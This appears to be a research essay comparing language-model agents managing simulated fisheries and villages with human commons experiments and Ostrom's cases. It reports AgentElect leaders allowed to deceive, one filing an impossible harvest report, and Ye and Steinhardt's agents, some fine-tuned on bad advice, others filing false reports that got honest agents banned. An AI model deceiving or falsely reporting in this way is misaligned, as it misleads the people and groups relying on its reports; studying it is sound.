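In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, each villager chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1 every round. The catch is proportional to both effort and stock, so the same effort brings in fewer fish as the lake empties. Every villager eats a fixed number of fish per round, and anyone whose savings fall below zero starves. The prompts don't describe how the fish regrow, so the villagers have to learn from experience how much fishing the lake can sustain.

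After fishing, each villager may punish one other villager, who loses some savings. Everyone then proposes a policy, the villagers vote, and the program adds the winning text to all their prompts. These features follow Ostrom's design principles for lasting commons. The researchers also write each villager's initial personal strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist. Villagers can revise their strategies after seeing how others are doing, which is this experiment's form of social learning.

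The maximum sustainable yield is 45 fish a round on the rich lake (r = 0.6) and 15 on the harsh one (r = 0.2), or 4.5 and 1.5 per villager. When few fish remain, they multiply by about 1 + r each round. If a village always takes a share f of the stock, the fish survive only if (1 − f)(1 + r) is greater than 1. The share must therefore stay below 37.5% on the rich lake and 16.7% on the harsh one.

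The same policy can therefore sustain the fish stock in the rich lake but not in the harsh one. If ten villagers fishing at full effort catch half the stock, they would have to keep their effort below 0.75 on the rich lake and below 0.33 on the harsh one, so a policy of 0.6 would work only on the rich lake. Villagers on the harsh lake would also have less time to correct a mistake. At full effort, their stock would fall below 5% of capacity after six rounds, compared with eleven on the rich lake.

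Gupta and colleagues chose growth rates and penalties near the boundary between cooperation and collapse, so that rules would make a difference. They first tested the design with agents that followed programmed rules and did not use language models. Stronger punishment generally helped these agents survive when r was between 0.25 and 0.75, a range that excludes the harsh lake. Altruistic groups did best on the harsh lake. On the rich lake, they sometimes starved because they fished too little. Groups that mixed altruists with selfish agents did best there.

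### Settling on a policy

The researchers then ran seven language models, with ten runs per condition. They stopped each run after 50 rounds, partly to save money and partly because most groups in preliminary runs had collapsed by then.

On the harsh lake, the smaller models overfished early and collapsed regardless of their starting strategies. The larger ones (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) lasted longer when they started as altruists. Model choice explained only 6% of the variation in survival time on the harsh lake, compared with 28% on the rich lake. On the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds.

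A run also counts as collapsed when the first villager starves, even if the lake still has fish. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled at relatively low catches on the rich lake, so some of their runs may have ended because villagers fished too little. Survival time here is therefore a poor measure of how long the fish lasted.

Gupta and colleagues print examples of the policies that two of the models proposed on the rich lake.

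| Round | Effort in DeepSeek-R1's policy | Effort in GPT-4o's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 or lower |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 or lower |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 or lower |
| 50 | 0.6 to 0.65, with penalties | 0.6 or lower |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by recommending full effort and claimed that the lake could sustain it. DeepSeek-R1 cut the figure to 0.6 within ten rounds, but GPT-4o took up to 30. Across the models, groups tended to overfish in the early rounds, and on the rich lake DeepSeek-R1's catches steadied around rounds 15 to 20. The policies therefore seem to have settled only after overfishing had begun to do damage, much as Ostrom expected of people learning by trial and error. These are single examples, so the timing is only suggestive. But if GPT-4o's example had ended after twelve rounds, its policy would still have been close to full effort.

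To find out what helped, the researchers removed the vote, the social learning or both, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only social learning lasted 17.6, and those with only the vote lasted 27.1. The average over all versions was 21.0, which implies about 23 rounds for groups with both if each version had the same number of runs. The vote therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and social learning may have reduced it. GPT-4o gained little from the vote. With the vote alone, its groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while those of the other two models averaged 32.3.

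Punishment was available in all these versions, so comparing them can't show whether it helped the language models. It did help the programmed agents, whose cooperation faded faster when the researchers switched punishment off in round 15. The paper describes punishment as costly to the punisher, but its list of parameters sets that cost at zero. This removes the usual incentive to leave punishment to others.

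Gupta and colleagues chose voting over conversation because, they note, forming norms through dialogue takes extra model calls every round, which limits the length of a run and the number of agents. Their method takes two calls per villager per round, or 1,000 for ten villagers over 50 rounds. A discussion in AgentElect can run to 50 messages, so 50 rounds of discussion could take 2,500 calls. Researchers with a fixed number of calls therefore have to choose between letting agents talk at length and giving them many rounds in which to learn. Gupta and colleagues warn that even their runs, which use voting, may be too short to show how norms change in the long term.

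### A lake with unpredictable growth

AgentElect uses GovSim's lake but makes the growth multiplier random. After each harvest, the program draws a number between 1.0 and 3.0, with every value equally likely, and multiplies the remaining fish by it, up to a total of 100 tons. The prompt gives the fishers this range, but they must choose their catches before the draw.

The sustainable harvest from a full lake varies with the draw.

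| Multiplier drawn | Sustainable harvest from 100 tons |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 33 |
| 2.0 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 60 |
| 3.0 | 67 |

The fishers learn little from one round about how much to take in the next. If they catch 40 tons and leave 60, the lake will be full again the next month two times in three, and they can then infer only that the multiplier was at least 1.67. If they find 72 tons instead, they can work out that it was 1.2, but the next multiplier is just as likely to be 2.8.

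A group also can't tell from the stock alone whether a decline came from overfishing or bad luck, so it needs to know the catches. Starting from 100 tons, a group that takes 40 tons and draws a growth factor of 1.2 finds 72 tons the next month, and so does a group that takes 64 tons and draws 2.0.

A quota that is safe on average can still deplete the lake when growth is random. On the original lake, where the fish double each month, agents could take 40 tons a month forever. With random growth, the same fixed quota has about a 5% chance of bringing the lake below 5 tons by the third harvest. Agents can avoid this by cutting the quota after a month of poor growth, so they need to agree on a rule for adjusting the quota as well as its initial size.

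### Agendas, elections and reports

In the main version of AgentElect, four of the eight agents are candidates and four are voters. Each cycle, equivalent to a month in GovSim, begins with a policy phase, when every candidate writes an agenda covering principles, quotas and enforcement. In the election phase, the voters read the agendas and elect a leader by plurality. During the harvest phase, all eight agents choose their catches privately, with the winning agenda in their prompts. The leader then reports on the harvest and opens the discussion, and afterwards the agents record what they want to remember.

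Altruistic candidates put the group first, prosocial ones want everyone including themselves to do well, individualistic ones care about their own income, and competitive ones also want to beat the others. Faulkner and colleagues ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for up to six cycles, and compared elected leaders with permanent leaders and with no leader.

The paper reports that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. Both figures combine results from all the models and settings, but the paper's tables give smaller gains. Averaged over the eight combinations of model, group size and instructions about honesty, the catch rises from 120 to 172 tons (43%) and survival from 3.0 to 4.7 cycles (58%). Averaging the eight percentage gains in survival instead gives 122%, but almost half of that comes from one setting, in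 which twenty GPT-4.1 agents lasted one cycle without a leader and 5.6 with elections.

In two of the eight settings, groups with elected leaders survived for slightly less time than leaderless ones. One was Gemini with instructions to be honest, where leaderless groups already lasted 5.9 of the six possible cycles, leaving almost no room for improvement. The catch in that setting was still higher with elected leaders, at 213 tons rather than 114, so the main benefit was better use of the fish.

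The timing of the agenda may explain much of the gain. GovSim's first discussion comes too late for many groups, but AgentElect's leaders write their agendas before anyone fishes. Their instructions are to keep the community going and say how they will set quotas. One altruistic candidate's agenda gives the example of a 40-ton limit, or 5 tons per fisher. Agents with that text in their prompts have a useful figure from the start, as GovSim's fishers did when the universalization sentence stated the safe catch.

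The elected and leaderless groups also differ in their members. Half the agents in an eight-member elected group are candidates, and the altruistic and prosocial candidates, which leaderless groups lack, generally catch less than the others.

Comparing elected leaders with permanent ones is a better test of elections. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader survived longer than groups with elected leaders in all eight settings and caught more fish in seven. Under a permanent competitive leader, the fish stock usually collapsed in the first cycle. Elections therefore helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out, as Faulkner and colleagues also note. Voters usually preferred prosocial or altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes.

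Elected leaders can still mislead the group, because only the leader sees the true harvest figures when writing the report. In half the settings, the instructions allowed agents to conceal or manipulate information. One competitive leader reported that 56 tons remained after eight fishers had tried to take 144 tons from a lake that holds 100. If the fishery survives, other candidates can expose a false report once they see the figures in a later cycle. Permission to deceive cut average survival from 5.4 cycles to 3.3 for GPT-4.1 groups of eight with elected leaders, but it made no real difference for the equivalent Gemini groups.

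### Reports, bans and warnings

Ye and Steinhardt's fishers can each take up to 100 fish a round from a lake that can hold 3,000. A code requires them to fish sustainably and report honestly. Each round, they see the stock and everyone's previous catch, and they may send messages or report one another. The program adds a caution if the stock falls below 40% of capacity, and a warning of imminent collapse if it falls below 20%.

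The researchers measure success by how well bans remove agents that break the code while sparing those that follow it, not by whether the fish survive. The growth rule still allows a rough estimate of what bans and warnings could do. The lake can replace at most 225 fish in a round. The table assumes that every agent takes the maximum and nobody gets a ban.

| Agents | Equal share of the maximum sustainable yield | Harvest that collapses the lake | Stock just before it |
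|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | 13th | 307 |
| 8 | 28 | 5th | 505 |
| 12 | 19 | 3rd | 994 |
| 16 | 14 | 2nd | 1,624 |
| 20 | 11 | 2nd | 1,200 |

In a group of four, the first warning would appear before the tenth harvest, leaving some time to react. Sixteen agents would get no warning, because the stock would collapse from 54% of capacity in a single harvest. A warning system that works in a small group can therefore fail in a large one, even though the fish regrow at the same rate.

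Bans can save the lake just by reducing the number of agents fishing. If one of the four agents were banned before the first harvest, the other three could take the maximum in all fourteen harvests and still leave the lake about half full. Two agents could never exhaust it, because the lake can replace more than the 200 fish they could take each round.

Whether bans remove the right agents depends on who files the reports. In the experiments, half the agents in each group were "bad". The researchers trained some of them further on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with fishing, and prompted the others to win at any cost.

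Under the simplest system, any report led to an immediate ban. The agents with extra training mostly filed accurate reports, and the system removed bad agents faster than good ones. The agents with aggressive prompts filed so many false reports that most of the group was gone within three rounds. This was a collapse in the number of fishers, though Ye and Steinhardt describe it as a collapse of the fishery. The simulation stops when fewer than two fishers remain.

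Each system's score measures how well it separates violators from other agents, with 1 meaning no better than chance. The simplest system scored 3.14 with the specially trained agents but 0.81 with the aggressive ones. Having a small language model check each report before a ban raised these scores to 3.76 and 1.24.

Two other systems also kept track of each reporter's reliability. In the first, the score is

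(2 + v)/(3 + v + f),

where v is the number of reports that the checking model accepted and f the number it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3, and one rejected report lowers its score to 1/2. Reports from agents with low scores count for less. This system scored 7.65 with the specially trained agents and 1.25 with the aggressive ones. The second system makes each further rejected report more damaging than the last, and it scored 4.47 and 1.91.

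A reputation takes several rounds to build. If 16 or 20 agents fished at the maximum, they would empty the lake of fish by the second harvest, before the program had recorded much about them. In such a fishery, a limit on the first catch would protect the fish better than a system that gradually identifies unreliable reporters.

### Which rules the agents made

One test of whether a rule emerged is whether it would exist if the agents had behaved differently. AgentElect holds an election every cycle whatever its agents do, so the researchers supplied that institution. Researchers also supplied the village's punishments and policy votes, and the bans in Ye and Steinhardt's fishery. Gupta and colleagues say their design lets norms emerge from within the group, which is true of the policies' content but not of the system for adopting and enforcing them.

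In AgentElect, by contrast, the agents set the quotas themselves. In one discussion among GPT-4o agents, the leader Julia proposed 4.1 tons each. Jack, who had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6, and Julia offered 5 and then 5.5. The program did not require any of these numbers.

Another group, with a permanent prosocial leader, had a limit of 5 tons per fisher by the end of the third month. In the fifth month, its members set up a working group to track the growth multiplier and recommend changes to the quota. The lake still held 76 tons before the sixth and last harvest. The working group is the clearest example in the three experiments of agents adding to the arrangements they started with, but the run ended a month later, too soon to show whether it would have had any effect.

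Agents also proposed rules they could not carry out. By round 40, DeepSeek-R1's village had adopted a policy of paying part of each villager's earnings into a common fund, and by round 50 the policy gave priority to villagers 0 and 5. The simulation has no action for giving fish to someone else, so the fund existed only in the prompts. AgentElect's candidates promised fines and suspensions, but Faulkner and colleagues leave enforcing group rules to future work.

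The voting village came closest to developing an institution in Ostrom's sense, because its members wrote the policy and decided whom to punish for breaking it. However, the researchers had provided both the vote and the penalty.

These experiments give some idea of how long agents take to settle on a limit once they have a way to adopt one. Agents took about three months in the AgentElect example and 10 to 30 rounds in the village. The experiments don't measure how long agents would take to decide that they need a vote, a leader or a penalty, because the program provided these from the start.

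## What people do with slow-growing resources in the laboratory

People in experiments also overuse slow-growing resources, sometimes even when nobody else can use them. When a group of language models overfishes a lake, the agents may have misjudged how fast the fish grow back, or they may have judged it correctly and taken too much anyway because the others share the loss. Experiments in which one person manages the resource alone rule out the second explanation.

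### One owner and no rivals

Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, asked 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, to manage the same simulated fish stock one at a time, each with exclusive rights to the fish. They still invested too much, with an average overcapacity of 60% and a stock 15% below its best level.

The damage was greater in an experiment with a slower resource. In *Are advice adhered to?*, Moxnes repeated a task from his 2004 paper. Each participant owns a reindeer herd and its winter pasture. In winter the reindeer live on lichen, and every 1,000 animals eat 4 mm of its thickness a year. The owner decides only how many animals to keep in each of 15 years. The previous owner had let the herd grow from 1,150 to 1,850, while the lichen thinned from 50 mm to 24.4 mm. Participants are told to reach the largest sustainable herd as quickly as possible.

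The lichen grows logistically, with a capacity of 60 mm. Its growth rate, r, is about one third, judging from the published figures. It grows fastest at 30 mm, where it adds 5 mm a year, enough to feed 1,250 reindeer. The best plan is to keep no reindeer in the first year, 1,056 in the second and 1,250 from then on.

Participants had enough information to see that the herd was too large. In the last recorded year, 1,850 reindeer ate 7.4 mm of lichen, but the lichen thinned by only 2.5 mm. It must have grown by 4.9 mm, enough to feed 1,225 reindeer. Moxnes expected few participants, if any, to do this calculation.

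The 33 participants who received no advice cut the herd by only 8% in the first year, to an average of 1,701 reindeer, which is 36% more than the maximum the pasture can support. By year ten, the lichen on their pastures averaged 12 mm, enough to feed only about 800 reindeer. With no animals grazing, it would take a little over four years to grow back to 30 mm, compared with little more than one year for the pasture they started with.

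Lichen keeps thinning for as long as the reindeer eat it faster than it grows. With a constant herd of 1,701, the lichen would lose 2 mm in the first year and more than 4 mm in the seventh, and run out in the eighth. Moxnes suggests that many people instead assume each herd size goes with a certain thickness of lichen, so that a constant herd means constant lichen. The owners received exact measurements every year, so late or faulty reports can't explain the mistake.

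The length of the run would have affected the result here too. An owner who kept 1,701 animals for seven years would have had a total of about 11,900 animal-years, which the best sustainable plan doesn't reach until year eleven. A ten-year experiment that scored people on output alone would therefore have ranked the ruined pasture above the healthy one. Moxnes also noticed that some participants enlarged their herds towards the end, despite being told to make the pasture last, so he compared the lichen in year ten, before this could distort the results.

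These owners had no rivals, so misreading the resource must be enough to cause overuse. Their instructions also ruled out selling off a slow-growing asset to invest the money elsewhere. Weak motivation may have contributed, as the only reward was a symbolic prize for the best result. Because the experiments included no groups for comparison, they can't show how much of a group's overuse comes from misreading and how much from conflict.

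The same design would be useful with language models. In GovSim's reasoning tests, a single model answers short questions, but Piatti and colleagues did not have one agent manage the lake alone for twelve months. If a model sustained the fish population alone but five copies of it together did not, sharing the lake would be the problem. There is some reason to expect that result, since each pasture agent that asked for half of the grass in the first month would have been right if it had been alone.

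### Facts, explanations and advice

An earlier reindeer experiment tested whether better information helps. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes had 48 people set reindeer quotas for a badly overgrazed district over 12 years. Their goal was to maximize income over an infinite future. All of them overexploited the lichen, and on average they earned 29% of the best possible income. Half earned less than 10%.

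Half of the participants received exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level. They earned 43% of the best possible income, compared with about 15% for the rest. A detailed explanation of how the lichen system works, given separately, had no significant effect. People who did relatively well seemed to follow a simple rule, lowering the quota when the lichen declined, with a lag of about a year and a half. So people can respond late even when their measurements are up to date.

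Telling GovSim's agents the safe catch likewise helped more than giving them only an ethical principle. But a growth curve is less helpful than a safe catch, because the manager still has to work out a quota from it and plan the recovery.

Moxnes's scoring method would also suit GovSim. It counted income over an infinite future, so a manager whose pasture was ruined after 12 years got a low score even if some lichen remained.

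In the later experiment, Moxnes also gave some owners conflicting advice from two experts. One wrongly advised them to keep 1,800 reindeer for the first few years. The other recommended the best policy, which was to remove the whole herd for a year and then build it up gradually. For 64 participants, this second expert was an "activist" who blamed the previous owner's greed, and for the other 70 it was a "systems analyst" who explained that grazing had exceeded growth.

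| | No advice | With the activist | With the systems analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average herd, first year | 1,701 | 1,240 | 1,450 |
| Average lichen in year 10, mm | 12 | 25 | 19 |

Both kinds of advice helped, but only 8% of participants removed the whole herd as advised, and more than half seemed unaffected. The activist, who gave no evidence about this pasture, had more influence than the analyst. The analyst's argument worked best with students who already had 9 to 15 hours of teaching on stocks and flows. Their lichen averaged 23 mm in year ten, compared with 13 mm for military personnel without that training.

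Language models seem more likely than these people to act on a correct figure, since many GovSim groups that otherwise failed survived when the prompt included the safe limit. But the program placed that limit in the agents' own memories, and no second expert contradicted it. A fairer comparison would give the models both the right quota and a plausible wrong one.

### Slow and fast growth across generations

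*An intergenerational common pool resource experiment* (Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh, 2004) varied the growth rate directly. About 160 people at the University of Bonn took part, in "generations" of three, and the analysis covers 144 of them. Each person chose an effort level from 1 to 8 once, and the next generation inherited the remaining reserves. Participants didn't know their place in the chain and couldn't talk to or punish one another.

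Within a generation, the three people together earn the most if each chooses 3. If all three care only about their own earnings, the equilibrium is for each to choose 6, because nobody can then gain by changing only their own choice. Each person then earns half as much as if all three had chosen 3.

Between generations, the reserves were multiplied by 1.875 − x/24 with fast growth and by 1.25 − x/24 with slow growth, where x is the total effort. In a third version, every generation started with the same reserves, regardless of earlier effort.

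People restrained themselves more when growth was fast. Their average effort was 4.38, compared with 5.42 when growth was slow and 5.27 when there was no link. The difference between the slow-growth and no-link conditions wasn't statistically significant, so knowing that others would inherit a slow-growing resource didn't measurably reduce its use.

The growth rule makes it possible to separate the effect of these choices from that of the growth rate.

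| Effort per person | Change in reserves per generation, fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the group's best | +50% | −12.5% |
| 4.38, the average with fast growth | +33% | −30% |
| 5.42, the average with slow growth | +20% | −43% |
| 6, the selfish equilibrium | +12.5% | −50% |

At any of these effort levels, the fast resource grows and the slow one shrinks. If the two groups had swapped resources, the fast one would still have grown and the slow one would still have shrunk. The growth rate alone determined whether a resource lasted, and people's behavior affected only how quickly it grew or shrank.

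With slow growth, even a generation that cooperates perfectly for its own benefit leaves less than it inherited. To keep the reserves constant, each person would have to choose 2, which is lower than the choice that is best for the group itself. Slow growth therefore adds a conflict between generations to the conflict within each generation.

Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation here than it was for the reindeer owners. Participants had a table showing what every combination of choices would earn them and how it would affect the next generation, so they didn't have to estimate growth. Fischer and colleagues also paid them for correctly predicting what the other two would do. People with the slow resource expected an average effort of about 4.25 from the others but chose 5.42 themselves, so many expected more restraint from others than they showed. People with the fast resource expected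 about 4.0 and chose 4.38.

The researchers conclude that knowing how hard the resource was to sustain encouraged free-riding. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the table discouraged people because it showed mostly decreases in the reserves when growth was slow, but only increases when it was fast. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that slower growth will make agents more careful, since it might make them give up on the resource instead.

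Other experiments suggest that people respond differently to growth. Kieslich (2017) compared slow, medium and fast growth and found that the rate affected how much people took, with the effect depending on their personality. *When money is not enough* (Testori, 2026) reports two experiments, each with more than 1,000 people, in which awareness of a future generation encouraged sustainable behavior. So the slow-growth result in Bonn, which comes from 48 people, is not a general rule about how people treat their successors.

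### When fast growth is not enough

Users in the Bonn experiment each decided only once, so they couldn't respond to one another. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, studied a repeated game in which each round's harvest affects the next round's stock. According to Chapman (2017), in *Decision Making in a Dynamic Common Pool Resource Experiment*, the stock also stopped regrowing below a threshold, as it does in GovSim.

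Their model predicts that self-interested users will preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough and deplete it otherwise. The earlier calculation for a selfish fisher on GovSim's lake is consistent with this prediction.

In the laboratory, fast regrowth was necessary for good management but not sufficient. Before the game, the researchers measured how willing each person was to follow a rule that cost them money. Groups managed the resource better when the researchers put people with similar willingness together. Even when the resource regrows fast, restraint is worthwhile only if others also hold back, and a committed rule-follower has more reason to expect that from a group of similar people.

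This complicates comparisons with GovSim, where five copies of one model form an almost perfectly sorted group. Randomly chosen groups of people would usually be more varied. Groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini fishers are closer to an ordinary human group.

People can sometimes manage a resource well without understanding the whole system. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of people harvested a renewable resource in continuous time. Some pairs settled at much higher stocks than others, and simple rules of thumb left about as much of the resource as the best equilibrium. A language model that has learned to take half of GovSim's fish may be using a similar rule, which would work only until the growth rate changed.

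### Talking, and effects that arrive late

Ostrom reported that isolated people overharvest less once they can talk, but the way they talk may matter. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman et al., 2014) compares a 1992 experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner with a 2013 one by Buckley and colleagues. The two had similar results when nobody could talk, but their results differed when people could. People talked face to face in the earlier experiment, while groups of twelve used a computer chat room in the later one. After 15 rounds, the chat groups' total effort had approached the selfish equilibrium, just as it did without any communication.

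The experiments also differed in other ways, including how much effort each person had to spend, so the chat room may not be the cause. Still, GovSim's agents can exchange only text, so a weak effect of conversation in GovSim would not distinguish its agents from people.

Both experiments repeated the same game, and damage didn't carry over from one round to the next. A regrowing stock is probably a harder test. Fischer and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason and Phillips in which groups cooperated less when the resource was dynamic than when it was static. In another experiment, by Herr and colleagues, heavy use made later use more costly, and people's shortsightedness made overuse worse.

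Evidence on delay comes from a task without a shared resource. *The Tragedy of Overshoots* (Moxnes, 2012) describes a simulator in which high-school students tried to reach a set blood alcohol level. Alcohol enters the stomach quickly but spreads slowly through the rest of the body, so someone still below the target may already have drunk too much. On average, the students overshot the target by 86%. Nobody else drank their alcohol or gained from their mistake, so rivalry can't explain the overshoot.

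This differs from the earlier calculation, in which the fishers received an old count of the fish. The students' current reading could be correct, but it did not yet reflect all the alcohol already consumed. In a comparable fishery, a catch would do most of its damage several months later, perhaps by removing young fish before they could breed. To learn how much delay people can handle, researchers would have to vary the delay while keeping the resource and the incentives the same.

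### Comparing people with language models

The human experiments and the simulations give the resource different amounts of time to respond. The reindeer experiment runs for three more rounds than GovSim but only about half as many doubling times of the resource.

| Experiment | Who decides | Rounds | Doubling times covered | What they know about growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reindeer owners | One person | 15 | 6.2 | Verbal description, 15 years of past changes |
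| Generations, slow growth | Three new people each round | 4 | 1.3 | Exact effect of every choice |
| Generations, fast growth | Three new people each round | 4 | 3.6 | Exact effect of every choice |
| GovSim | Five copies of a model | 12 | 12 | The doubling rule and an example |
| Energy reserve, ratio of 1.2 | Four copies of a model | 24 | 16.5 | Partly wrong description, that day's inflow |

The reindeer owners and the energy agents both used somewhat more than the resource could replace, and the stock declined over several rounds. The owners overgrazed even though they had a correct description of growth and a full record of the past, which the energy agents lacked. Correcting the agents' instructions might therefore not be enough to save their reserve, and if the agents still overused it, they would be acting much as the owners did.

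None of the reindeer owners caused an immediate collapse like those in GovSim's first month, but they had much less opportunity to do so. To strip the pasture in a single year, an owner would have needed more than 6,000 reindeer, over three times the herd they inherited. The inherited herd also gave owners a starting point for their decision, whereas GovSim's fishers begin without any catch history and can each ask for all the fish in the lake.

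The studies also define failure differently. Lichen at 12 mm is 60% below its most productive level, which Moxnes treats as serious mismanagement. But it is still at 20% of capacity, far above the 5% threshold for collapse in GovSim. In the Bonn experiment, slow-growing reserves used at the average rate would still be at 11% of their starting level after four generations. Both the average pasture and these reserves would count as sustained under GovSim's rule.

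The samples also differ, because the 33 reindeer owners without advice might each have misread the pasture in their own way, while five GovSim runs with one model can all repeat the same mistake. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite laboratory studies of people in which uncertainty about the stock and differences between participants increased overuse, but the agents in their energy experiment faced neither.

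These differences rule out a direct ranking of people and models. A fair test would give both the same resource, records and limit on the first harvest, and score them on the same measure. It would include both single managers and groups, because a model could be better than people at calculating growth but worse at sharing the harvest.

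## How long real communities took to build rules for their commons

Most of the laboratory participants worked within rules that the researchers had set. Outside the laboratory, some communities wrote their own rules and kept them for centuries. Ostrom compared such cases in *Governing the Commons* and found that their specific rules varied widely, but that eight broader features kept recurring. She called them design principles:

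1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Limits on use suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more labor, materials or money.
3. Most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors who are users, or who answer to users, check the resource and what people take.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offense.
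6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups manage local matters within bigger organizations.

These principles describe institutions that had already lasted. In *Analyzing Long-enduring, Self-organized, and Self-governed CPRs*, the book's chapter on the cases, even the youngest set of institutions is more than 100 years old. Knowledge Problem's *Difficult Thinking About Institutional Change III* points out that Ostrom didn't claim the principles were necessary or sufficient, only that they made success more likely. The list doesn't show how long a new group will take to acquire these features, or how much of the resource will be left by then, but the histories of individual communities give a better idea.

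### Alanya's fishing rota

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers worked the coastal waters off Alanya, in Turkey. Unrestrained fishing had led to hostility and sometimes violence, and competition for the best spots was raising everyone's costs. About half the fishers belonged to a local cooperative, whose members began experimenting with ways to share the fishing sites. They needed more than a decade of trial and error to arrive at the system Ostrom describes.

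Each September, the licensed fishers draw lots for named sites, which are far enough apart that a net at one doesn't block fish from the next. Each fisher moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May. This gives everyone an equal chance at the migrating fish. The rules take little effort to enforce because whoever has a good site that day will arrive early and notice an intruder. Fishers have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

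Ostrom says the fishers experimented with various maps and systems, but doesn't list the ones they dropped. Her account also gives no figures for the fish stock, so we can't tell from it how far the stock fell in those years. The rota solved a conflict over places to fish and doesn't itself limit the total catch, whereas GovSim's fishers have to agree on how much to take.

The fishers may also have had only ten or so chances to test a complete arrangement in that decade, if they changed it once a season. A GovSim run has about as many rounds, but the fishers could talk every day between changes.

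Ostrom also warned that outside changes can come too quickly for a group to adjust. In Taşucu, another fishery in southern Turkey, shrimp trawlers began entering the local cooperative's waters in 1983, according to *Making the Commons Work*.

### Valencia's weekly water court

On May 29, 1435, 84 farmers who shared two irrigation canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve written regulations on water rights, shares in good and bad years, maintenance, the election of officials, and fines. The meeting was probably routine, although Ostrom treats it as a milestone. It is unusual because its minutes survived. Some of the rules were already in use before 1238, when Christian forces took Valencia from its Muslim rulers, so the date of the meeting doesn't show how long the farmers took to develop their institution.

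The farmers needed rules because rain was scarce and the river's flow varied greatly from year to year, which led to fights over water. A water court has met on Thursday mornings for centuries to settle disputes, and the farmers on each canal elect their chief officer every two or three years. In the Middle Ages, they also elected inspectors to advise that officer, while today they elect an executive committee.

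The rules also change with the water supply. When water is abundant, farmers take what they need whenever there is water in their canal. When it is low, they take turns. In a severe drought, the crops that need water most get it first, and officials increasingly decide how long each farmer may irrigate. AgentElect's fishers, whose fish stock grows unpredictably, would also need rules that change with the supply.

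In Castellón, which had a similar system, officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, usually of no more than a few pennies. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and that officials recorded about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those chances. The guards must have missed some, but she notes that even several times that number would still mean good compliance.

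These farmers could recover from mistakes that would ruin a fishery. A bad rule could lose them a crop, but it couldn't destroy the source of their water. Valencia had little water storage until a large dam opened in 1951, so taking too much one year did not reduce the river's flow the next.

### Californian wells and a falling water table

The groundwater basins of southern California could be depleted. In the Raymond Basin, around Pasadena, pumping had exceeded the safe yield in almost every year since 1913. The safe yield is the amount that users can pump each year without running the basin down. Pasadena sued the other main producers in 1937, and a state investigation found that users were pumping about 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could supply 21,900. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre one foot deep.)

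Thirty of the 32 parties agreed to share the necessary cut in pumping rather than fight the case to the end, and the court made the limits binding in 1944. In a passage quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Ostrom says that negotiating ended the pumping race sooner and at lower cost than a court proceeding could have. Even so, the overuse had lasted about three decades.

Water producers in the nearby West Basin found it harder to organize. The basin was larger, no single producer was big enough to lead the negotiations, and seawater threatened some producers' wells more than others. After a 1944 report warned that the basin could be destroyed, the major producers set up a committee. On the committee's advice, they formed a permanent association, commissioned a survey of other water sources and considered a lawsuit like Pasadena's. They began the suit in 1945, agreed on an interim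 cut in pumping that took effect in 1955, and obtained a final judgment in 1961. While they negotiated, pumping continued to draw seawater into the basin.

The Raymond Basin could survive decades of overuse partly because its refill depends mainly on rain and runoff, not on how much water is left underground. Pumping a third too much therefore removes about the same extra volume each year. In GovSim's lake, fewer fish means less growth, so the same proportional excess would cause a collapse in month two, or in month 14 at g = 1.1.

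### Adding the failures

All three communities eventually found workable rules, which raises an objection to Ostrom's list of features. Researchers who study only institutions that survived can't tell whether those that failed had the same features. Her evidence on Valencia also came largely from works that defended the irrigators' democratic traditions.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies and coded 77 cases, including many failures. For each principle, they counted successes and failures among the communities that followed it and those that didn't. Some of their counts are below.

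| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties rise with the offense | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |

At least twice as many cases supported each of Ostrom's principles as contradicted it. The link with success was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except nested organizations. These results are a good answer to the criticism that Ostrom only described communities that had survived.

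It doesn't show which came first, though. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which villagers were more likely to hire guards when their forest was in poor condition, so monitoring can be a response to decline. Long survival may also give a community time to add courts and penalties, so the principles may partly result from survival. Researchers also probably have little evidence about commons that collapsed before their users wrote any rules.

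The review also found successes without graduated penalties. In one Zimbabwean district, people preferred to spend their time reaching consensus on water use rather than imposing sanctions. GovSim's agents also rarely threatened one another, which alone isn't evidence of a failed institution. Cox and colleagues conclude that the principles are probabilistic.

### When making rules seems worthwhile

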